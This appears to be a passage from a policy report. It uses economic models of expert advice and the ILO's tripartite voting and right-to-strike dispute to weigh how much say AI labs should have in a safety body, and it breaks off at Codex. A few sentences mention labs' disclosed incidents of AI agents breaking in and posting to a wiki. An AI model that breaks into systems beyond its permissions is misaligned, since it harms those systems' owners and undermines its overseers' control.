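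### Seats and votes

These results suggest that the right role for companies depends on how far their interests diverge from the public's on the question at hand. Labs and the public may want nearly the same method for measuring a system's abilities, for example, so a body loses little by letting the labs' engineers write it. Their interests may differ so much on how dangerous a system must be before its developer has to withhold it that neither the labs' unchecked advice nor their vote is worth having. A company's advice as an observer is most useful when its bias is small, but that is also when letting the company decide does the least harm.

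A second company may bring new facts about its own products. But on questions where all companies want the same answer, a safety body learns roughly as much from one industry observer as from twenty. A seat for an opposed party, such as a civil society group, is more useful than another industry seat.

Advice may also have the same effect as a vote in yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the lab with a bias of 0.2 is the only source of advice on whether the threshold should be 0.4 or 0.6. When it recommends 0.4, the truth is below 0.3, so the body should agree. When it recommends 0.6, the truth is between 0.3 and 1, with an average of 0.65, so the body should agree again. The lab therefore decides the outcome every time, even though it has no vote. A body that has to approve or block the release of an AI system would be in this position if its only information about the system came from the developer.

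### Where the assumptions fail

The body in these examples knows the size of the lab's bias. A real one has to guess, and a wrong guess does the most harm when the body has let the lab decide. If it believes the bias is 0.05 and lets the lab decide, it expects a loss of 0.0025. If the bias is really 0.3, the loss is 0.090, thirty-six times as much. Companies' biases can also point in different directions. A large lab may want a strict threshold that burdens smaller rivals, while a small lab wants a lax one, so companies can sometimes act as checks on each other's advice. This does not work where the whole industry shares an interest, for instance in keeping embarrassing incidents private.

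If a dangerous AI system could do irreversible harm, a threshold that is too lax is worse than one that is equally far too strict, but squared errors weight the two equally. Suppose instead that errors on the lax side count three times as much. The body's best guess without advice then falls to about 0.37, and letting the lab decide is better than guessing only if the lab's bias is below about 0.21, rather than 0.29. The case for giving companies control therefore gets weaker as the possible harm grows.

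The theory also assumes that the expert already knows the truth. In 2026 the labs often had only the records that contained it. In October OpenAI disclosed four incidents from June, three of which it had not become aware of until August or September, and Anthropic had to search its files to find its own incidents. Each company decides how hard to look and what to look for. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who chooses what to learn. If the expert will make the decision, it learns what serves its own interest. If it can only advise, the decision-maker discounts that information, so in the cases they identify the expert gathers information that is equally useful to both. The decision-maker then does better by consulting the expert than by letting it decide, the reverse of Dessein's result. An expert who chooses what to learn is probably the more realistic assumption for AI, because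 labs choose which dangers to test for.

Krishna and Morgan's result depends on both experts being perfectly informed. A civil society group that has never seen a lab's records cannot contradict what the lab says about them. Outside researchers could expose the wiki incident because the agents had left their posts on a website, while Anthropic's transcripts were stored on its own servers. A party with opposing interests therefore needs access to evidence as well as a seat on the body. Anthropic has signed an agreement that lets METR see transcripts and question employees about its incidents, initially for eight weeks, but it did so voluntarily.

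Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes two traditions in the economic literature, one in which experts can withhold facts but not lie, and one in which they can say anything. It studies a middle ground, where experts can lie but face a penalty for it. Frontier labs fall in this middle ground. Outsiders cannot verify most of what the labs say about internal systems, but a leak, a lawsuit or an investigation may later expose a false statement. In early December the European Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents' break-ins. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission could open formal investigations within the month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The larger the penalty for a false answer, the closer the labs come to Milgrom and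 Roberts's case, in which the only way to hide a fact is to stay silent.

Dessein compares advice with full control, but a company with a vote in an international body has only limited power, which can be modeled as a cap. Suppose a lab has a bias of 0.3 and may choose any threshold up to 0.7. If the right threshold is below 0.4, the lab chooses the one it prefers, which is 0.3 too high. If the right threshold is above 0.4, the lab chooses 0.7, which is never more than 0.3 off. The body's expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.083 if it ignores the lab and 0.090 if the lab decides freely. So even a company with strongly opposed interests can improve a decision, provided that governments set the limits beforehand and stick to them. With a cap, unlike a veto, the lab knows in advance what it may do, and within the cap it has no reason to disguise what it knows.

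A body can also divide control by subject. Alonso (2009) found that this can work when two activities are complementary, meaning that doing more of one makes it worth doing more of the other. Giving an expert control over one activity can then improve the expert's advice about the other enough to make sharing control worthwhile. When the activities are substitutes, sharing control makes the advice worse and is never worthwhile. For example, an AI body might decide which systems need tests and let labs design the test equipment, since wider testing makes better equipment more valuable. It should be more careful about sharing control over two safeguards that can replace each other.

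How much a vote is worth also depends on who else votes. At the ILO, governments hold half of the votes, and employers and workers hold a quarter each. If employers and workers vote as opposed blocs and a simple majority decides, employers need more than half of the governments to win. If the workers' seats went to governments instead, employers would need only a little over a third of the governments. The workers' votes therefore raise the share of governments that employers must win over, whatever the workers know or say.

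## A vote for employers and workers at the International Labour Organization

When governments founded the ILO in 1919, they gave employers and workers votes alongside their own, a system called tripartism, largely to prevent unrest. Strikes had spread across Europe and the Bolsheviks had taken power in Russia, so the founders ruled out a purely advisory role for labour. *A Challenging Ménage à Trois* (La Hovary, 2015) cites historians who describe the new organisation as an "insurance against revolution".

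### From proposal to treaty

The ILO writes two main kinds of rules. A convention is a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. A recommendation is not binding and often adds practical detail to a convention.

A convention starts in the Governing Body, which sets the agenda of the yearly conference and has 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers. They usually decide by consensus, but any of them can lose a vote. A new proposal can go on the agenda at the first meeting that discusses it only if every member agrees, according to Boockmann's *Decision-Making on ILO Conventions and Recommendations*. Employers can therefore delay a proposal on their own, but they cannot stop a majority from adopting it later.

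The ILO's permanent staff then compare the law in member countries, ask governments what obstacles they see, and draft a text. Delegates normally discuss it at two conferences, most often in consecutive years. They do the detailed work in a committee, where employers and workers often send specialists in place of their voting delegates. Companies' practical knowledge probably enters the text mostly at this stage.

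Committees weight the votes so that governments, employers and workers each have a third of the total, however many people they send. Any member can propose an amendment, and a simple majority decides. If employers and workers agree on a wording, they can outvote all the governments.

The committee's text goes to the full conference, where employers' and workers' delegates may vote against their own governments. If a country's workers' delegate stays away, its employers' delegate cannot vote, and vice versa. The conference rarely changes the committee's text, though it can by simple majority. Adopting a convention takes two-thirds of the votes cast for and against, and the ILO publishes how each delegate voted.

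Even then, the convention does not yet bind any country. Governments must submit it to their legislatures, normally within a year, but they need not recommend ratification. A country that ratifies must accept the whole text unless the convention offers options. Most conventions need only two ratifications to come into force.

Delegates can adopt a convention, which binds the countries that ratify it, or a recommendation, which is non-binding. In 1983, workers on one committee tried to turn a planned recommendation on vocational rehabilitation into a convention. They lost a show of hands, demanded a recorded vote and won narrowly. Since 1987, a committee that receives only the text of a recommendation from the conference has needed a two-thirds majority to make that change. A united employers' group has a third of the weighted votes, so it now needs almost no outside support to keep such a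 text non-binding.

### What it takes to block a convention

The ILO has 187 member states. If all of them sent full delegations of four, the conference would have 748 votes, with 374 held by governments and 187 each by employers and workers. Defeating a convention would take 250 votes, because the remaining 498 would fall just short of the two-thirds needed to adopt it. If all employers voted against and all workers voted in favour, employers would need another 63 votes from governments. That is about 17% of the government votes, or 32 countries if both government delegates from each country vote alike.

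| Decision | Votes: governments, employers, workers | Government votes employers need if all workers oppose them |
|---|---|---|
| Set the agenda in the Governing Body | 28, 14, 14 | 15 to win |
| Amend the text in committee | One-third each | Just over half to win |
| Amend the text at the full conference | 374, 187, 187 | 188 to win |
| Adopt the convention | 374, 187, 187 | 63 to defeat it |

So employers can defeat a text much more easily than they can write one. The threat of defeat also helps them earlier, in committee, because governments that want a convention have a reason to accept employers' changes if other governments are wavering.

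Employers can also try to defeat a convention by abstaining. The vote is void if the votes for and against total less than half the number of delegates attending the conference and entitled to vote. Abstentions do not count towards this quorum, so they can be more effective than votes against when turnout is low.

Suppose 600 delegates have registered but only 400 turn up to vote: 200 from governments, 100 employers and 100 workers. If all the employers vote against a convention, it still gets 75% of the votes, and they need 34 other delegates to join them to defeat it. If all the employers abstain, the other 300 votes just meet the quorum, and one more abstention voids the result. At a full conference, employers could block a convention more easily by voting against it, since they would need only 63 others to join them, compared with 188 if they abstained. In 1986 the conference agreed to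 count abstentions towards the quorum, but that change had not come into force when Boockmann wrote, around 2000.

### How delegates have voted

Boockmann analysed the final votes on the 67 conventions that the conference adopted between 1960 and 1997. Most of the votes against and most of the abstentions came from employers. Roughly one in ten employers' votes went against a convention, while governments rarely opposed one and workers almost never did. Employers objected mainly to rules on working conditions other than health and safety, and to a lesser degree to rules on employment policy.

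They never defeated a convention in a final vote during those years. About 90% of votes were in favour until the 1980s, and about 80% in the 1990s. Most of the opposition in the 1990s was to two conventions, on part-time work and on workers' claims against insolvent employers. Two recommendations failed for lack of a quorum, in 1961 and 1962.

These final votes understate employers' influence, because by then the committee has usually settled the text. Boockmann counted 3,026 votes in the 125 non-maritime committees that worked on conventions and recommendations in the period, but he did not work out which side won them. His figures for abstentions are also incomplete, because some delegates do not vote at all, and the records rarely show whether they wanted to prevent a quorum or had lost interest.

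The calculation that employers need 63 government votes assumes that all employers vote the same way. Koenig-Archibugi, in *Nongovernmental voters in international organizations*, examined 159 votes taken between 1966 and 2006 and found that employers were often divided. Workers' delegates were very cohesive and normally agreed with one another more than delegates from the same country did. Two earlier studies cited by Boockmann also found that workers were the most cohesive of the three groups. If a fifth of the employers at a full conference voted in favour of a convention, the rest would need about 100 government votes (27%) to defeat it.

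Koenig-Archibugi also found that national delegations from democracies were less united than others, after allowing for other political and economic factors. This is probably partly because employers and unions in a democracy can more safely oppose their government. Delegates cannot vote in secret on the adoption of a convention, so some of the 187 employers' votes may effectively give an authoritarian government a third vote rather than represent business.

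Neither study measures what employers gained in committee by threatening to oppose a text. For that, particular disputes are more informative.

### Fishing and supply chains

In 2005 the conference voted on a convention for people who work on fishing vessels. Most employers abstained, and the votes for and against fell just short of the quorum, so the convention failed even though a large majority of those voting supported it. After further negotiation, the conference adopted a new text in 2007 that lets countries with weak institutions phase in some requirements. It came into force only in 2017. By abstaining, employers delayed a binding rule and gained another round of bargaining, but they did not prevent the rule.

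Employers have not yet had to vote on a treaty about supply chains. In 2016 the conference discussed working conditions in multinational companies' supply chains. Unions wanted a new convention, while employers argued that the main problem was poor enforcement of national law. A 2020 meeting on what the ILO should do next ended without agreed conclusions.

Platform work, such as taxi driving or food delivery arranged through an app, could have gone the same way. The union-side lawyer Jeffrey Vogt recounts that an expert meeting on it in October 2022 also ended without conclusions, after strong employer opposition and a late-night walkout. But in 2023 the Governing Body decided to start negotiating rules over the employers' objections. This suggests that employers' power depends heavily on whether governments are willing to set the agenda without consensus. Employers hold 14 of the 56 votes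 in the Governing Body, so they cannot keep a subject off the agenda without government support.

### The platform work convention

In the first round of negotiations, in 2025, delegates decided to write a binding convention and an accompanying recommendation. CICOPA's *Is this a giant leap in the making* gives the vote as 1,480 to 1,064, totals that presumably reflect the weighting of votes in committee. The United States, Japan and China opposed a convention, according to *With strong Brazilian support, ILO decides to create convention* (Guimarães, 2025). The World Employment Confederation's *International Labour Conference 2025* (2025) records that employers welcomed the plan for the convention to set out principles and avoid excessive detail. But delegates got through only about 15% of the text that year.

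Negotiators finished the convention on the night of 11 June 2026, and the conference adopted it the next day as Convention No. 193, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. China and Japan voted in favour this time, according to Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* (2026).

Most of the employers who voted probably supported it too. RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes cooperatives and similar enterprises, lists two governments as voting against, the United States and New Zealand, and eleven as abstaining. If both delegates of each government voted alike, these governments cast 4 of the 8 votes against and 22 of the 36 abstentions. Employers and workers together would then account for only 18 of the votes against and abstentions, or 20 if Dawn is right that Germany, which RIPESS lists as abstaining, voted in favour. Some employers may have stayed away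 without declaring an abstention.

Business organisations were pleased with parts of the outcome. The lead negotiator for employers was Ewa Staworzynska of the United States Council for International Business (USCIB), which represents American companies. On the day of the vote, USCIB (2026) reported that negotiators had "firmly rejected" a presumption of employment, under which the law treats platform workers as employees unless the company proves otherwise. A European Union directive already contains such a presumption. USCIB also praised the protection of companies' commercially sensitive information. Roberto Suarez Santos, head of the International Organisation of Employers, welcomed each country's freedom to decide employment status under its own law (reported by The Nation Thailand).

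Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*, written from a pro-union position, describes clause by clause how the wording changed. The table compares some of the adopted clauses with stronger versions that were under discussion.

| Subject | Stronger version | Convention No. 193 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment status | Presumption that platform workers are employees | States ensure correct classification, "guided mainly by the facts" |
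| Pay | An "adequate" level | At least the applicable minimum wage, for employees only |
| Information about pay | At regular intervals | In a timely manner |
| Automated systems and basic rights | Platforms must not infringe the rights | States must ensure responsible use |
| Automated decisions, such as blocking an account | Human review | Review with "appropriate human involvement" |

The evidence that employers caused these changes is stronger for some clauses than for others. Labour Review attributes the new wording on classification directly to them, and USCIB welcomed the failure of the presumption. *New ILO convention recognizes AI as a tool for labor management* (2026), by the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, reports that employers, supported by the United States, argued that the ILO had no mandate to regulate technology and that rules on automated systems would intrude on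 commercial secrets. The convention still covers automated systems, but employers obtained a general duty on states to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. Derechos Digitales fears that companies will use this duty to keep their algorithms secret.

Employers also lost several arguments. The convention covers people whom platforms call self-employed, and it protects all platform workers in areas such as safety and harassment. Some employers objected that a platform cannot control how customers treat a driver or a cleaner, but unions and governments kept the clause on harassment by customers. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them, and a worker can demand a written explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects access to work.

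The World Employment Confederation, which represents employment agencies, wanted a stricter rule. Its *ILO Reaches Compromise on Digital Platform Work* (2026) explains that it had hoped for a ban on charging job seekers fees but did not get one. Such a ban would protect workers, and it might also benefit agencies that already charge employers instead, much as limits on trucks benefited railways in Stigler's example.

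### Whether employers improved the convention

The employers' changes affected some aspects of the convention's technical quality differently from others. They made the convention easier to carry out across 187 countries with very different labour laws, because a country can now ratify it without adopting a single definition of an employee. Although the European Union has its own presumption of employment, it welcomed this flexibility in *ILC114* (2026), a closing statement for its member states that Norway also joined.

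Other changes made compliance with the convention harder to check. An inspector can establish whether a company reports pay every week, but people can dispute whether a report is "timely". "Appropriate human involvement" is also vague, and could mean anything from a proper review to a clerk who approves whatever the system proposes. Vogt insists that only a real review by someone with power to change the decision will satisfy the clause, but a court or an ILO supervisory body may have to decide.

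Lawyers on the workers' side disagree about how much the change from "primarily" to "mainly" will matter. Labour Review counts the article on classification as a loss and warns that companies could exploit the added phrase "among other elements", for example by pointing to drivers who pay a subscription to use an app. Vogt replies that the French and Spanish versions, which have equal authority, still use words that mean "primarily". De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads the added phrase as leaving room for countries to adopt a presumption of employment themselves. Vogt and De Stefano both have an interest in a generous reading, because Vogt works with unions and De Stefano assisted the Workers' Group in the negotiations and had drafted a convention for the international trade union confederation.

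The missing recommendation weakened the result more obviously. It would have given governments detailed guidance on applying the convention, but delegates did not finish it. Human Rights Watch (2026) attributes this to a lack of time, and the World Employment Confederation attributes it to the sensitivity and controversy of the negotiations. The two explanations are compatible, since disputes over the text take up negotiating time.

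Employers clearly influenced the convention, but the available evidence does not prove capture under the four-step test. The ILO's mandate to improve working conditions establishes a public interest, and the EU's presumption of employment was an available alternative. USCIB's statement is good evidence that employers worked against such a presumption. But governments had their own reasons to reject one, since many wanted to keep control of their employment law. It is also debatable whether a presumption would serve people who want to remain self-employed.

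It is harder to say how much of this influence came from the vote. Companies could have lobbied governments without one, and the United States took their side on algorithms anyway. Employers had no veto over this text, because even if all of them and all 13 governments that RIPESS lists had voted against it at a full conference, they would have had 213 votes, 37 short of the number needed to block it. But a stricter text might have lost more governments, and because employers held a third of the committee vote, any text that workers and governments had not agreed on needed employers' support.

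The EU called it unacceptable that employers and workers reached an agreement and then presented it to governments as a "fait accompli". Governments could not have overturned the agreement in committee, because employers and workers together hold two-thirds of the votes there. Governments had little chance to discuss parts of the convention, although they would have to ratify and enforce it.

The agreement between employers and workers shows that both sides preferred the text to the alternatives they expected. The text may still leave out something that neither side was willing to fight for, such as clear instructions for the inspectors who must enforce it. In Krishna and Morgan's model, advice is reliable when experts with opposed interests recommend the same thing. Those experts advise separately, whereas employers and workers bargained with each other, so the result may not apply to their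 agreement.

The private bargaining also limits the transparency of formal roles. Anyone can read how delegates voted on the convention, but not how the two groups reached their deal. A South African employers' delegate who helped lead the ILO's 1998 committee on child labour defended this practice, saying that delegates could reach consensus only off the record, in corridors and coffee shops, where they can test possible solutions without being attacked in public.

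### Ratification

Employers who lose a vote in Geneva can keep campaigning at home, where governments decide whether to ratify. Boockmann estimates that a member state has a 16.6% chance of ratifying a convention within ten years of its adoption and a 25.3% chance within 25 years. He counted only countries that belonged to the ILO when it adopted the convention, with exceptions for short absences, so that new members would not distort the estimates.

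There are large differences behind the averages. After 25 years the figure is 39.1% for industrialised democracies and 21.4% for other countries. It is 49.4% for conventions on basic human rights and 23.6% for all others. Wealthy democracies also differ among themselves. By 1999 Spain had ratified 126 conventions and the United States had ratified 12.

Boockmann's figures do not consistently support the idea that employers' opposition reduced ratification. Countries ratified conventions on working conditions, which employers opposed most, less often than other conventions. But they also ratified health and safety conventions less often, although employers seldom voted against those. They ratified conventions on employment policy more often, although these drew some opposition.

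This comparison is crude, because subjects differ in cost and in how many countries they concern. The two studies leave open whether conventions that employers voted against gained fewer ratifications, because Boockmann did not test this for individual conventions and Koenig-Archibugi studied voting, not ratification. A proper test would compare conventions on similar subjects and allow for governments' own opposition, which could reduce both the votes in favour and the number of ratifications.

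Many governments vote for conventions that they never ratify, and the same may happen with Convention No. 193. It takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, but it will protect workers only in countries that ratify and enforce it. The United States, home to some of the largest platforms, voted against it.

### The dispute over tripartism

Critics of tripartism blame it for weak standards that few countries adopt. La Hovary reports that some scholars think the ILO has become trapped in its own structure, and that the legal scholar Anne Peters argues tripartism explains why conventions get so few ratifications. Unions can make a narrower complaint about Convention No. 193. Employers opposed having a convention at all and, after losing that fight, helped to write one with many general clauses.

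La Hovary answers that not all conventions have low ratification rates and that a convention's subject probably matters more than the ILO's structure. Labour rules touch the most sensitive political disputes, over how far governments should control markets. Boockmann found that countries ratify human rights conventions about twice as often as other conventions, which is consistent with this reply because governments, employers and workers vote on both kinds. Defenders also argue that employers and workers bring practical experience and give the rules an authority that governments alone could not.

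Compromise plausibly makes standards more workable, especially since countries cannot attach reservations when they ratify. A single rule that suits rich countries may be unusable in poor ones, and emerging economies have long complained that conventions are too rigid. But a compromise can also do less for workers in each country that ratifies. If a strict convention would be ratified by a quarter of the ILO's members, about 47 countries, a compromise that halves the benefit to workers in each country would need about 94 ratifications to do as much good. Compromises have often fallen far short of that. The conference adopted most of the conventions in Boockmann's sample by wide margins, but countries still ratified them slowly.

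The critics seldom compare tripartism with a realistic alternative. If employers lost their vote, workers would lose theirs too, and employers would still lobby governments. The fishing and platform work conventions suggest that an organised opponent with equal votes can limit what employers remove from a text if enough governments want a rule. Equal votes have helped workers less where governments were reluctant, as on supply chains. They also do not prevent conflict after a convention is in force, as a dispute since 2012 over the right to strike has shown.

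Other bodies may find the arrangement hard to copy. La Hovary cites two legal scholars, Christine Chinkin and Alan Boyle, who warn that the ILO is so unusual that it is hard to draw wider lessons from it. In many countries, employers and workers are both organised, each side with its own members and money, and their interests conflict on most questions that come to a vote. In many other fields, companies face no opponent organised in the same way.

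## When a voting group blocks enforcement: the right-to-strike dispute

Employers who fail to stop an ILO convention still have a say in how the ILO supervises it. Since 2012, their opposition has kept one ILO committee from reaching conclusions about the right to strike, although most of the countries concerned accept that this right exists.

A veto is the power to stop a body from acting. Some vetoes come from a written rule, like those of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Others arise in practice, when a body will not act unless every group agrees. A veto may only let a group prevent decisions, whereas capturing the body lets it shape them. A veto may be enough for an industry that wants weak enforcement, but it is of little use to one that wants strict standards to keep out rivals, because that industry needs the body to act.

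### How the ILO checks compliance

The ILO cannot fine a country that breaks a convention, so it relies on reports, expert comments and public discussion. The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) describes this process. Governments send the ILO periodic reports on how they apply conventions. The Committee of Experts, 20 legal specialists whom the Governing Body appoints in a personal capacity, reads these reports along with information from unions and employers' associations. It publishes an "observation" when it finds a serious problem, and sends the government a "direct request" when it has a technical question or needs more information.

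In the next, political stage, a committee of government, employer and worker delegates at the yearly conference chooses some of the experts' observations to discuss. In practice, employers and workers have to agree on the list of cases. Employers can therefore stop the committee from discussing an observation, though they cannot dictate what the experts write.

Two other routes do not depend on that list. Unions and employers' associations can complain to the Committee on Freedom of Association, which has six members from each of the three groups. The Governing Body can also appoint a commission of inquiry when a country or a conference delegate complains that another country has broken a convention.

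### From disagreement to breakdown

Convention No. 87, which the conference adopted in 1948, protects workers' and employers' freedom to form organisations. Novitz and Hendy (2026), in *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards*, count 158 ratifications. Article 3 gives these organisations the right to organise their "activities" and formulate their "programmes", but the convention never mentions strikes.

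The ILO's supervisory bodies gradually read a right to strike into Convention No. 87. In 1952 the Committee on Freedom of Association called the right an essential part of trade union rights, without connecting it to the convention. In 1959 the Committee of Experts suggested that a ban on strikes might breach the convention. The Committee on Freedom of Association, where employers fill a third of the seats, connected the right to the convention in 1977, and the Committee of Experts concluded in 1992 that Article 3 covers strikes.

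Employers' delegates on the conference committee began to object in 1989, disputing both the experts' reading and their authority to interpret conventions. Wolters Kluwer's *Right to Strike at the International Court of Justice* dates the objection to 1994 and the end of the Cold War. The timing gives some reason to doubt that the wording was the employers' only concern, because strikes had earlier embarrassed communist governments. In 1984, for example, a commission of inquiry into Poland found that the convention protects the right to strike. But the experts were also stating their view more firmly during these years, which could explain the timing.

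At the 2012 conference, the committee was due to examine a new survey in which the experts restated their position. Employers called the comments on strikes illegitimate and refused to discuss any case that concerned Convention No. 87 or referred to a right to strike. Workers strongly disagreed, and the two groups could not agree on a list of cases. The committee therefore examined no cases of non-compliance that year under any convention, including those on forced labour.

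The committee later resumed its work but has since left the right to strike out of its conclusions on Convention No. 87. The other supervisory bodies continued to address it. In 2022 the Committee of Experts asked Kiribati to amend its strike law, and Kiribati replied that it had done so. In 2023 a commission of inquiry into Myanmar again found that the convention protects strikes. Employers had blocked only one stage of supervision, but it is the stage where a government has to answer for its conduct in front of other governments, employers and workers.

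### Eleven years of talks

In 2013 employers asked for a note in the experts' reports saying that the ILO's tripartite bodies had not approved the experts' views and that these views did not bind any country. They argued that the ILO's constitution gave the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, the authority to interpret conventions.

The two sides then found some common ground. In 2014 the experts said that their opinions were non-binding, but that their work required them to determine what conventions mean. The Governing Body, including its employer members, welcomed this statement by consensus. In February 2015 its government members declared that freedom of association could not be fully realised without a right to strike, but they did not say that Convention No. 87 itself protects the right. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87*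 (2026), there was then no clear majority for taking the question to court.

Since 1919 the constitution had allowed an outside body to settle disputes, but only if a majority agreed to refer them. The workers' group requested a referral on 12 July 2023, with support from 36 governments, including Brazil, South Africa and all European Union members. Employers objected that the workers had not followed the usual procedure for setting the Governing Body's agenda.

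The ILO (2023), in its request to the Court, describes how the chair ended this argument. The constitution requires a special meeting if at least 16 members of the Governing Body ask for one in writing. The Governing Body's rules also let 12 members of the workers' group demand one, and all 14 signed a letter demanding it. Employers then used the same rules to get a meeting on their proposal that the 2024 conference start negotiating a new standard on the right to strike.

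On 10 November 2023 the Governing Body voted by 33 to 21, with two abstentions, to ask the Court whether Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. Employers have 14 votes, so at least seven other members opposed the referral. If employers and workers each voted as a bloc, 19 governments were in favour, seven were against and two abstained. The next day the Governing Body declined to put the employers' proposal on the 2024 agenda.

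The workers' original request included a second question, on whether the experts had the authority to derive a right to strike from the convention and to specify its limits. The Governing Body removed this question before the vote.

### What the Court decided

The Court invited the International Organisation of Employers, the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) and four other organisations to take part alongside states. One participant urged the judges not to answer, arguing that doing so would decide a dispute between employers and workers without their consent. All fourteen judges rejected this argument, so one side's refusal could not stop the Court the way it had stopped the conference committee in 2012.

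On 21 May 2026 the Court advised, by ten votes to four, that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. It reasoned that strikes fall within the ordinary meaning of an organisation's "activities" and are one of the main tools unions use to pursue the convention's aim of better working conditions. It also relied on two UN human rights treaties that refer to the convention, one of which expressly protects the right to strike. All but four of the countries that have ratified the convention are party to at least one of these treaties.

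The Court gave "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, but used them only to confirm a conclusion it had already reached. It did not say who may strike, when, or what restrictions a government may impose.

The employers' vote at the ILO gave them no special status when the Court interpreted the convention. Some participants had argued that the drafting records deserved extra weight because they reflect negotiations between governments, employers and workers. The Court disagreed and applied the ordinary rules for treaties between states. Under those rules, it could not find that all the countries that had ratified the convention agreed on its meaning, because some of them objected.

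### The employers' case and the workers' reply

The employers' first legal argument is that governments never agreed to protect the right to strike, because the convention sets out rights in some detail and does not mention strikes. The drafting papers give this argument some support. In 1948 the ILO's permanent staff noted that several governments had stressed that the proposed convention dealt only with freedom of association. The staff expected the conference to consider the right to strike under a separate agenda item on conciliation and arbitration.

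Employers also object to experts making law. The members of the Committee of Experts do not represent governments, employers or workers, and member states never formally approved the committee's reading of the convention. If the experts can add a right that the text does not mention, a government cannot know what it is accepting when it ratifies. This concern applies to any body that lets specialists interpret rules that others negotiated.

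Employers say they accept the right to strike and want the ILO to negotiate its limits. IOE's *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue*, written after the 2023 referral, proposes that the conference's 748 delegates define the scope of the right in a new standard. Countries disagree, for example, about whether civil servants or hospital staff may strike, and employers see negotiation as the only lasting way to settle such questions. They said the referral resulted from a "forced vote" that ignored attempts to reach consensus.

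Workers reply that freedom of association has little value if a union cannot strike, since striking is its main way to put pressure on an employer. The Court accepted much of this argument, and added that the convention lets governments restrict the rights of the armed forces and police but does not exclude strikes. The Court found the drafting papers inconclusive. They are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the ILO's questionnaire had asked governments only about strikes by public officials.

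The experts' opinions do not bind anyone, and the employers had joined in welcoming the 2014 statement that the experts must determine what conventions mean. Workers could also point out that eleven years of social dialogue had failed. They had a tactical reason to refuse a new standard, since a new convention might contain more limits than the experts had accepted and would start with no ratifications, while Convention No. 87 already had more than 150.

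The dissenting judges took the employers' legal objections seriously. Mishra reports in *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* that Peter Tomka thought the convention protects the formation, autonomy and internal administration of organisations, but not particular forms of economic action. Xue Hanqin called the ruling "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation". Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, agrees with the Court that the convention protects strikes but criticises how it dealt with the consent of states.

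### Capture, obstruction or legitimate disagreement

The employers' legal position was legitimate. Four judges sided with them, and Wolters Kluwer lists six governments that also did during the case: Bangladesh, Belize, Costa Rica, Japan, Panama and Switzerland. The employers had a financial interest in their position, but they could still have held it in good faith.

The employers' conduct in 2012 is harder to defend. They could have discussed the strike cases and recorded their objection to the experts' reading, but they refused to agree to any list that included those cases. Workers could have saved the session by accepting a list without them, but this would have let employers decide which parts of a ratified convention the committee could examine.

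In 2013 the employers said that only the Court had the authority to interpret conventions, but ten years later they opposed asking it to do so. They opposed the workers' request from the start, when it still asked about the experts' power to specify the limits of the right, and their objection then was to the procedure. This weakens their best defence, which is that the final question was too narrow because it left out the scope of the right and who should define it.

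This looks more like obstruction than capture of the ILO. Employers did not get the convention rewritten, the experts kept to their reading, and the Governing Body outvoted the employers. But capture can also affect enforcement, and the conference committee's silence on strikes since 2012 comes closest to that. Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* describes how employers, by objecting loudly and repeatedly, could claim that the ILO was divided, which weakened the authority of a reading that had stood for decades.

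To prove capture, a critic would have to show that the committee's silence on strikes made enforcement worse and that this harmed the public. Wolters Kluwer cites an ITUC survey in which 131 countries, 87% of those covered, restricted or banned strikes in 2025, the highest level since the survey began. The figure is consistent with weaker supervision, but ITUC is a party to the dispute and governments have their own reasons for restricting strikes. A better test would compare how governments responded to the committee's conclusions on strikes before 2012 with how they responded to the experts' comments alone afterwards.

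### An outside referee and rules for deadlock

The Court did not need both sides to agree, so it could answer a question that the ILO's own members could not settle. But it could do little until it received the case, eleven years after the breakdown, and the judges took another two and a half years to answer. A new international body could shorten the wait by letting any voting group refer a dispute about the meaning of a rule to a court once the dispute has blocked the body's work for, say, a year. To discourage trivial referrals, it could require support from a minimum number of governments.

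The Court also answers only the question it receives. The Governing Body dropped the question about the experts' powers, so employers can accept that the right exists and still deny that the experts may define its limits. The legal force of the answer is also open to argument. The Court's advisory opinions are generally not binding, but under the ILO's constitution members refer disputes over interpretation "for decision", and the Governing Body emphasised this when it asked for the opinion.

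ITUC (2026) expects ILO supervision of the right to strike to resume fully. Employers had said in 2023 that they would continue to press for negotiations whatever the Court advised. According to TWN, the ILO expected its Governing Body to consider a response at the 358th session in November 2026. The outcome was still unclear from public reports as of early December.

Even with a referee who ruled quickly, the 2012 session would have needed a rule for what happens when the groups cannot agree. The ILO could provide, for example, that if employers and workers have not settled the list by the second day of the conference, the committee will examine the 20 cases that the experts consider most serious. Neither group could then prevent the discussion by refusing to agree. An AI safety body would need a similar rule if labs helped to choose which incidents it investigates, because a lab with an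 embarrassing incident would benefit from having no list.

Such a rule has drawbacks. The ILO cannot force governments to comply, so its conclusions probably carry more weight when both employers and workers support them. A group that keeps losing votes may also stop cooperating or supplying information. A body can reduce these problems by using the fallback only to decide which cases to examine, while still seeking consensus on its conclusions. Under this arrangement, employers in 2012 could have contested every conclusion about strikes, but they could not have prevented the committee from discussing the other cases.

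## Taking part without a vote: companies in Codex food standard-setting

Employers could stall an ILO committee because it would not act without their agreement. Food companies cannot block the Codex Alimentarius Commission in this way, because only governments vote there. They can still take part in almost every stage of writing a standard, and some of their staff do so as members of government delegations.

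### How Codex makes a standard

Under its statutes, the Commission aims to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade. Its committees write limits for pesticide residues and additives, rules for labels, and standards for particular foods such as infant formula.

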